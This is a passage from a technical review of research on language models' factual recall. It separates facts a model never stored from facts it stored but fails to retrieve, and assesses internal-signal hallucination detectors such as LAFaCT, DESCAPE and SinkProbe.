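GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 98%. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 couldn't recall 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figure was 26%.

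In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts tested at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures rose from 13% to 33% at 12 billion and then barely changed, but a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model had encoded, recall failures fell from about 90% in the smallest Gemma to 41% in the largest. This suggests that recall improves with size, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily get better at recall.

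Rare facts were harder to recall than to store. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed pages.

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction but 74% when asked in reverse. The gap disappeared in multiple-choice versions of the questions, so Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have stored the link in both directions. But picking the right option can take less knowledge than producing the answer. In the Love and Money example, the reversed question rules out one of its own four options, Friends Again.

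Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Models trained to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Recalling these facts doesn't take several steps of logic, so thinking probably helped the models reach facts they had stored.

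Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking helps with one-step facts, but that inventing facts while thinking makes a wrong final answer more likely. Further training may reduce the need for thinking. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on a model's own right answers can make direct recall reliable without adding new knowledge, but only for facts that the model already produces occasionally.

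### How far the percentages can be trusted

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model reliably answers all four questions about it. This increases the number of recall failures, because a model that reliably answers three of the four still counts as failing. For 40% to 50% of the facts that didn't count as known, the larger models without thinking failed only on reversed questions. Asking only in the original direction would show many fewer errors.

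The passage may also help a model guess the answer. The researchers used a language model to remove facts that were easy to guess from the passage, but a passage of about 100 words can still narrow the options. Running the encoding tests on events from after a model's training ended would show how often the model passes without having stored the facts.

Stronger models have appeared since, but the available scores for them don't separate encoding from recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* contains factual questions from a range of economically relevant fields. Claude Fable 5.1 leads its accuracy ranking with 68%. An earlier version of the ranking listed GPT-5.5 at 57% and Gemini 3 Pro at 56%. Claude Fable 5.1 may have stored more facts, recalled them better, or both. These scores also suggest that Gemini 3 Pro's 98% encoding rate may not hold for facts more specialised than those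 on Wikipedia.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Some apparent recall failures are failures of expression. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The model's accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores in other subjects hardly changed.

The researchers then examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the answer. For example, the model might begin with the right answer and run on into an explanation, which was marked wrong because the scoring required an exact match. With four solved examples in the prompt, the model answered 90.0% of the 300 correctly.

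Since 90.0% is more than 77.3%, the examples must also have fixed at least 38 answers that had some other problem. Some of these may have been correct answers worded in a way the scoring didn't accept. Others may have been wrong names, which are closer to real recall failures.

This is a smaller problem for Calderon and colleagues, whose grader accepts different wordings and sets aside answers it can't judge. It matters more for studies that compare the first few words of a model's answer with a reference answer, as Jiang and colleagues did.

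### Errors that rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether any rewording of the question corrects them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, varying the paraphrase, instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers correctly in any version, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If it gives a confident wrong answer in every version, they call the error a "confabulation". They separately count errors where the model is never right but admits uncertainty in some version.

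The table gives their results with and without an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know". The last four rows cover seven detection methods based on uncertainty.

| | Corrected by rewording | Persistent | Admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, without the invitation | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with the invitation | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, without the invitation | 36% | 34% | 23% |
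| Missed by detectors, with the invitation | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Detected errors then corrected, without the invitation | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Detected errors then corrected, with the invitation | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

The invitation moved most persistent errors into the uncertain group. Detectors missed half of those that remained, and methods based on uncertainty corrected almost none of them. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

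Kim and colleagues treat the persistent share as an upper limit on how many answers are out of reach, because one more paraphrase might still bring out the right answer. But the other group may be too large, because one lucky guess is enough to put an error in it. If a model guesses correctly 2% of the time and its guesses are independent, it has about a 45% chance of at least one right answer in 30 attempts. For the typical question in this group, only 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

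These results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant difference in average scores between their casual wordings and those close to Wikipedia's. The average would stay the same if changing the wording let a model recall some facts but made it miss about as many others.

### Getting the first token right

A model that gets a question wrong can sometimes give the right answer when it is supplied with the answer's first token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 open models. On questions whose answer has at least two tokens, supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

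The first token also gives the model a clue, so a model given "P" as the start of an Olympic host city might guess "Paris" without having stored the fact. To check for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one from the same answer type, to which the model assigned about the same probability. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the models often had some information about the right answer, but the preference is too weak to rule out guessing in individual cases.

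In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how available the right answer was just before a model responded, by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that could start it. In nine Qwen and Llama models, this total was at least 20% in 16% to 47% of errors, and this share of errors increased with model size.

But in about four fifths of these cases, the model started with an acceptable token and then went wrong, as when it answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that "Adam Smith" was a likely answer. The clearer cases, in which the right answer had substantial probability but the model produced a different first token, made up only 3% to 10% of all errors, and became more common as models got larger.

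### Stored for one kind of question but not another

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that different question formats can depend on different parameters for the same fact, although calling a fact "stored" suggests that they all use the same ones. For facts about countries' official languages, they searched OLMo-2-7B for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that each format needed. Removing the set for one format lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in that format, and by no more than 8% in the others. The search favoured sets that had little effect on the other formats, so the formats may also share parameters that it didn't select.

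Elhelo and colleagues also followed OLMo-3-7B through its training. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model could give a fact in one format and was competent at another, but still couldn't give it in the second. Facts that the model first learned to pick from options or judge true or false were especially unlikely to carry over to formats in which it had to produce the answer. This is another reason to doubt that success on reversed multiple-choice questions shows a fully stored link.

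Models seem to use several of these sets when they think. In Gemma 2 9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the set for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers but only 12% to 30% with thinking. Removing another format's set lowered accuracy more with thinking than without it. In some recall failures, then, the model may have stored the fact in a form it can use to complete a passage but not to answer a short question.

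### Why these are not enrichment and extraction failures

A recall failure can begin at either enrichment or extraction. A model can store a fact and still fail to load it onto the subject's vector, so an enrichment failure is not always an encoding failure.

Che and Li copied vectors between names and showed that a model can store facts under a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", but fail to load them from a rare one, such as the abbreviation "BFP4F". This is a recall failure in the model's behaviour and an enrichment failure in its internal processing.

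Passing the encoding test also doesn't show that the subject's vector contains the fact. The Love and Money passage begins with the band's name, so the name's vector is essentially the same as in a short question that begins with the name. If a model completes the passage but fails the question, something else in the passage must have helped, perhaps the names of the other musicians.

| | Right attribute not loaded onto the subject | Right attribute loaded, but another selected |
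|---|---|---|
| **Encoding failure** | The model invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about. | The model associates "London" with any British company. It has never learned that this one is based there, and answers "Leeds". |
| **Recall failure** | The model knows a game by its full name but not by its abbreviation. | The model gives Isaac Barrow's field correctly after one prompt that begins with his name, but not after another. |

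For the invented birthplace, one would expect weak attention to the name, an active "unknown" signal and probabilities spread over many cities. This case is the best tested. Probes separate invented names from real ones well, and a model can't have stored facts about someone who doesn't exist. Cheang and colleagues found similar signals when errors about real people depended little on the subject, but they didn't sort those errors by whether the model had stored the fact.

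The game's abbreviated name should produce much the same signals, since its vector also contains little that later heads can use. A detector could flag the error but couldn't tell whether the system should look the fact up or just use the full name. Che and Li's copying experiment confirms where this failure begins, but it didn't test whether an error detector would flag it. The same may apply to many reversed questions. A model might load "Bobby Paterson" when it reads "Love and Money" but not load the band when it reads his name, though this also needs testing.

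In the Isaac Barrow example, signals at the name should look normal, and the failure should appear only at the position where the model predicts the answer. Two experiments partly support this. When Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuned Llama-2 became less accurate on certain subjects, its knowledge scores for those subjects stayed high. In many of the prompts that failed in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the right answer ranked near the top in some layer, but the model still gave a wrong one. Checking that rank requires knowing the right answer, as does Yeom and colleagues' measurement.

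Signals at the British company's name would depend on how much else the model has learned about the company. This error would count as an extraction failure under Yu and colleagues' sorting rule, although the model had no stored fact to extract.

These expectations assume that the model does not strongly associate the subject with a wrong answer. If it does, as in an associated error, attention to the subject can look normal even when the model never stored the right fact.

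Kim and colleagues found that detectors that read a model's internal values caught persistent errors more often than errors that rewording corrects. Persistent errors probably include more facts that the model never stored, so this is rough evidence that encoding failures leave stronger internal signals than recall failures. But the detectors used several kinds of internal signal, not specifically attention to the subject or the contents of its vector.

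The Gemma 3 models would allow a more direct test, since Calderon and colleagues have already sorted the models' failures by behaviour and anyone can record their internal values. Researchers could compare attention to the subject in encoding and recall failures, using subjects of similar popularity. If attention is equally weak in both, a system can't use it to determine whether the model has stored the fact. If attention is weak only in encoding failures, a detector based on it would miss most of the errors that Calderon and colleagues found in the strongest models, provided those models behave like Gemma.

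## Do the signals work outside short factual prompts?

A prompt like "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" suits a recall detector well because it names one subject, leaves out one fact, and ends where the answer begins. The detector also needs access to the model's internal values and a set of answers already labelled right or wrong. These conditions rarely all hold for ordinary text.

### What a biography lacks

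In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B for a biography of George Washington. The first of the model's four sentences gives his dates and years as president. The second mentions his birth to a planter family in Westmoreland County, Virginia, a degree from the College of William & Mary, and his later military career. All of this is true except the degree.

SAT Probe measures attention to the subject, but by the end of the model's second sentence, the subject has appeared in the request, in the first sentence, and as "he" in the second. Software that links pronouns to names could find all three mentions. Someone would still have to decide whether to add up the attention, take the largest weight, or use only one mention. The later mentions also differ from the first because their vectors can contain information from any text the model wrote before them, including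 its mistakes.

The biography has no single prediction position either. Its claims begin at many different tokens, and most tokens, such as "the" and "to", don't begin a claim. The false claim is even harder to detect. Washington had no college education, so no correct answer exists once the model has written "he graduated from the". The error began at "graduated", which a detector looking for names and dates would skip.

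Labelling is slower too. The second sentence contains several true claims and one false one, so a single label wouldn't show which part is wrong. Ryu and colleagues scored biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into separate claims and checks each one against a source.

People outside the company that runs a closed model can't record its internal values. To check biographies written by GPT-3, *LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fed the finished text into Llama-2 7B or Qwen2.5 and recorded those models' values instead. This can help find false sentences, but it measures how one model processes another model's text, so it can't show that GPT-3 failed to recall something.

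### Finding the tokens that matter in a long answer

The LAFaCT method needs no marked subject or prediction position, because it learns which tokens of an answer to examine. First, a small classifier learns to predict whether the whole answer is right from the middle-layer vector at its last token. A technique called DeepLIFT then traces this prediction back to the answer's tokens. It compares the prediction with the one the classifier would make if every token were meaningless padding, and divides the difference among the tokens. If $S_i$ is the size of token $i$'s share, the token's score is

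$$C_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

LAFaCT keeps the highest-scoring tokens until their scores add up to at least 0.8. If six tokens score 0.40, 0.25, 0.18, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, it keeps the first three. A second network reads the middle-layer vectors of these tokens in order and combines them into one vector. LAFaCT then finds the five most similar right answers and the five most similar wrong answers in its training data, and chooses the group with the higher average similarity.

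The table compares LAFaCT with two other trained detectors on the chat version of Llama-2 7B. LLM Factoscope uses internal values from just before the model starts its answer. MIND combines the last token's vector with the average over all tokens.

| AUROC | Factoscope | MIND | LAFaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
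| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MedQuad (medical questions) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

On TriviaQA, the task most like a short factual prompt, the detector that stopped before the answer did as well as LAFaCT. On mathematics and medicine, where answers average more than 100 tokens, it scored about 0.09 lower. Llama-3 8B showed the same pattern. The position before the answer therefore seems to hold most of the useful signal when the answer is a few tokens long, but not when it is a paragraph. These results are weaker evidence about recall itself, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem often comes from a reasoning error.

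LAFaCT worked best when it selected tokens only from the answer. When it could also select tokens from the question, including any names, its AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The subject can still affect detection, because attention has already brought information from the question into the answer's vectors.

LAFaCT still needs labelled answers, preferably to similar questions. When Wang and colleagues trained it on four of the datasets and tested it on the fifth, its average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.74. On TriviaQA it scored 0.71, while a method based on the model's output probabilities, which needs no labels, scored 0.81. A few labels from the dataset being tested helped a lot. With only 66 training answers from TruthfulQA, LAFaCT scored 0.83 on that dataset.

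It also scored 0.73 to 0.75 on summaries of news articles, where the facts come from the source text. For GPT-3's biographies, the study used a different measure that depends on how common errors are, so those scores can't be compared with the AUROCs.

One of LAFaCT's failures resembles an associated error. Llama-2 repeated the common misconception that Stegosaurus and T. rex lived closer together in time than T. rex and humans, and LAFaCT did not flag the error. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's vectors looked normal because it had learned the misconception as a fact.

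### Looking for spikes as the model writes

DESCAPE, a method by Ryu and colleagues, scores each possible next word while the model is still writing, so it doesn't need a finished answer. To find the layers that matter most for facts, they first took TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly, set the MLP updates to zero in seven neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The largest drop came from layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and from layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B, although the peak in Qwen was less distinct.

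The search didn't cover the first eight layers, where removing MLPs might also disrupt basic language processing. Those layers probably do much of the enrichment, but the search couldn't have identified them as the most important.

Once they have chosen the layers, they give each candidate token $v$ a score:

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the token's normal probability and $p_{\text{off}}(v)$ is its probability with the chosen MLPs switched off. If switching them off lowers the probability of "Finland" from 0.6 to 0.003, the score is the natural logarithm of 200, or about 5.3.

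In correct answers, names and numbers had high scores and words like "the" scored near zero, so the score can identify factual tokens without manual labels. In wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, tokens in the false part of the answer had unusually high scores more often than other tokens did. A strong association with the wrong answer could produce this result, although one might expect wrong answers to depend less on stored information.

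A simpler explanation is that the false parts contain more names and numbers. The other tokens include words like "the", which score near zero whether or not the answer is right. Ryu and colleagues don't describe comparing tokens of the same type. Their figures also show that high scores are normal for correct facts. In one test, factual tokens scored almost 10 points higher on average than function words, while DESCAPE treats any score above 3 as risky. The study gives no AUROC for detecting errors with this score.

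Instead, DESCAPE uses the score to choose between possible next tokens:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v) - 0.5\,\max(0,\ \delta(v) - 3) + b(v)$$

The bonus $b(v)$ is 0.3 if $\delta(v)$ is at least 0.5 but below 3, and zero otherwise. In one example, the question is which country in Northern Europe has had the best PISA school test results since 2015. Llama-3.1 normally answers "Finland", but with DESCAPE it gives the reference answer, "Estonia". For illustration, suppose "Finland" has the probabilities above, and "Estonia" has a probability of 0.3 normally and 0.05 with the MLPs off. "Finland" then scores −0.51 − 1.15 = −1.66. "Estonia" has a $\delta$ of 1.8, so it gets the bonus and scores −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90. This is the higher score, so DESCAPE selects "Estonia".

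DESCAPE's effect on biographies varied a lot between models. It raised the share of supported claims from 47.1% to 67.2% in Llama-3.1, but only from 47.0% to 47.9% in Mistral and from 40.7% to 40.8% in Qwen. Ordinary beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and picks the most probable, did slightly better than DESCAPE on Mistral and Qwen.

Much of Llama's gain may not come from the score either. In a smaller test of 100 samples, the same search procedure reached 57.8% with the penalty and bonus switched off, and 61.6% with both switched on.

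DESCAPE does have a practical advantage over other detectors. A small network learns to estimate $\delta$ from a single run of the model, so its training needs no answers labelled right or wrong, and it adds only about 10% to the computing time. But Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it stored but failed to retrieve.

### Prompts in other languages

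A detector trained on English prompts might not work on the same questions in Chinese. Llama-3.2-3B often recalls a fact in English and then converts it to the language of the prompt. Lu and colleagues tested the model in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In about a fifth of its errors, the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, which suggests that the model recalled the fact but failed to convert it.

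The share of errors that count as failed conversions depends on which layer is examined. At layer 26, the right English answer ranked first in 957 of the 1,877 errors, so about half would count. Some correct answers also seem to be reached without going through English, since the English answer did not rank first at layer 21 in 123 of the 508 correct cases.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the model uses the same components in other languages by removing the five attention heads that mattered most for each relation in English. This clearly hurt performance on non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly. On prompts where it hadn't found the English answer, removing the heads had little effect on either the right answer or the one the model gave, so the model had apparently not been using those heads much when it failed.

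They then tried to strengthen recall directly. They averaged the model's vectors at the end of prompts that began with five solved examples. When the model answered without examples, they added this average at layer 3, at double strength. Both the correct English answer and information about the relation then reached the prediction position more often. Removing the English heads now reduced performance on these prompts, which suggests that the model had started using them.

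Combining this recall vector with the translation vector described earlier raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across the five languages. The largest gain, 37.6 points, was in Chinese, where accuracy had been lowest. The model had answered only 2.4% of the Chinese test prompts correctly and had failed to convert any of its correct English answers into Chinese.

These gains are good evidence that recall and conversion are separate points of failure, since each vector improved the stage it was meant to improve. But the translation vector also increased the number of correct English answers, and the recall vector acts so early that it could help just by making the task clearer. Solved examples worked better than the recall vector. The study covers only one model and ten relations.

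A detector could look for failed recall by measuring how active the English heads are, but it would miss answers that the model recalls in English and then fails to convert. It would also have to examine the last layers to catch those. Lu and colleagues didn't build a detector for either failure.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Many systems put the relevant facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, gave Llama-2 7B questions about films together with a list of up to 20 facts, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". They took two measurements while the model wrote each answer.

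The first measurement is attention to the answer path, meaning the facts that connect the question to the right answer. Its score is the attention the path receives minus the attention the rest of the input receives, averaged over all heads and layers. If the path receives 86% and everything else 14%, the score is 0.72, close to the median in this experiment. The second measurement, called semantic alignment, is how closely the vectors of the answer's tokens match the supporting facts. A low score suggests that the answer is poorly grounded in the text supplied.

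The table splits the answers into high and low groups on each measure and gives the share of wrong answers in each group. Two-step questions require the model to combine facts.

| Attention to answer path | Grounding | Films, one step | Films, two steps | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
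| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

In every comparison between groups with similar attention, poorly grounded answers had more errors. Among poorly grounded answers to one-step questions, those with strong attention to the path had about half as many errors as those with weak attention, but on two-step questions they had three times as many. Grounding is therefore the more consistent sign of error, although attention made a larger difference on two-step questions.

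Li and colleagues attribute weak grounding to the feed-forward layers (MLPs). However, they measured the running vector near the end of the network, and that vector includes updates from attention as well as from the MLPs. Their data show that the representation of the answer moved away from the supplied facts, but they don't show that the MLPs caused this.

In recall from parameters, the prompt contains the subject but not the answer, and weak attention to the subject may mean that the model has little to retrieve. Here the answer path already contains the answer, and overall attention to that path was slightly higher when the model answered incorrectly. A detector that learned from recall to treat strong attention as a sign of correctness could therefore rank wrong answers above correct ones. The model can also answer from its parameters instead of the supplied facts. Every recall signal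 might then look normal, even though the answer contradicts the document.

Each measure correlated only weakly with correctness on the one-step questions (−0.05 for attention and 0.15 for grounding). A classifier using both reached AUROCs of 0.83 for Llama-2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B. These scores don't show how well the classifier would work in practice, because finding the answer path requires knowing the right answer.

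### Detectors that need no subject

A detector doesn't have to find the subject if it uses attention to every token. SinkProbe, a classifier by Binkowski and colleagues, uses attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much more attention than others. For each head, it averages the attention that each token receives from later positions and keeps the highest averages. A logistic regression then uses these averages, without information about which tokens they came from, to predict whether the answer is wrong.

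The strongest sink is usually the marker at the start of the text. Most of the others are spaces, punctuation and similar tokens, and many of them are in the answer. SinkProbe therefore bases its prediction mostly on tokens that carry little meaning themselves.

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, its AUROC was 0.88 on TriviaQA, 0.79 on real Google questions, 0.82 on TruthfulQA and 0.81 on school mathematics. Its lead over the next-best method was usually about 0.01, often less than the variation between test runs. All the other methods also used attention, so the results don't show whether SinkProbe does better than using the model's confidence.

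Binkowski and colleagues argue that several earlier attention detectors implicitly depend on sinks. They show that the features of one detector, which treats attention as a network of connections between tokens, exactly equal each token's sink score minus its attention to itself. This older method also did well in Wang and colleagues' tests, scoring 0.863 on TriviaQA with Llama-2 7B, slightly above LAFaCT's 0.858.

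The argument is looser for the other detectors. One compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. Its features can't be calculated from sink scores, but the two are linked because each head's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to a sink leaves less for other tokens.

The same link applies to SAT Probe, although Binkowski and colleagues don't discuss it. If a head at the prediction position gives 0.9 of its attention to the start marker, the subject can receive at most 0.1. Sinks therefore limit the attention that SAT Probe can measure, but they don't determine how the remaining 0.1 is divided between the subject and the other words. Sink scores also average over many positions, while SAT Probe uses only the attention from one. For both reasons, attention to the subject isn't necessarily just another measure of sinks.

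Neither the study nor the tests of LAFaCT compare SinkProbe with SAT Probe. The two probes' published scores come from different models and questions, and SinkProbe has the advantage of seeing the finished answer. SAT Probe has a practical advantage because it needs the attention weights from only one position, while SinkProbe needs them from every position. Binkowski and colleagues note that computing SinkProbe's scores efficiently would require special software. A fair comparison would run both probes on the same short prompts, limit SinkProbe to attention within the prompt, and include the model's confidence as a baseline.
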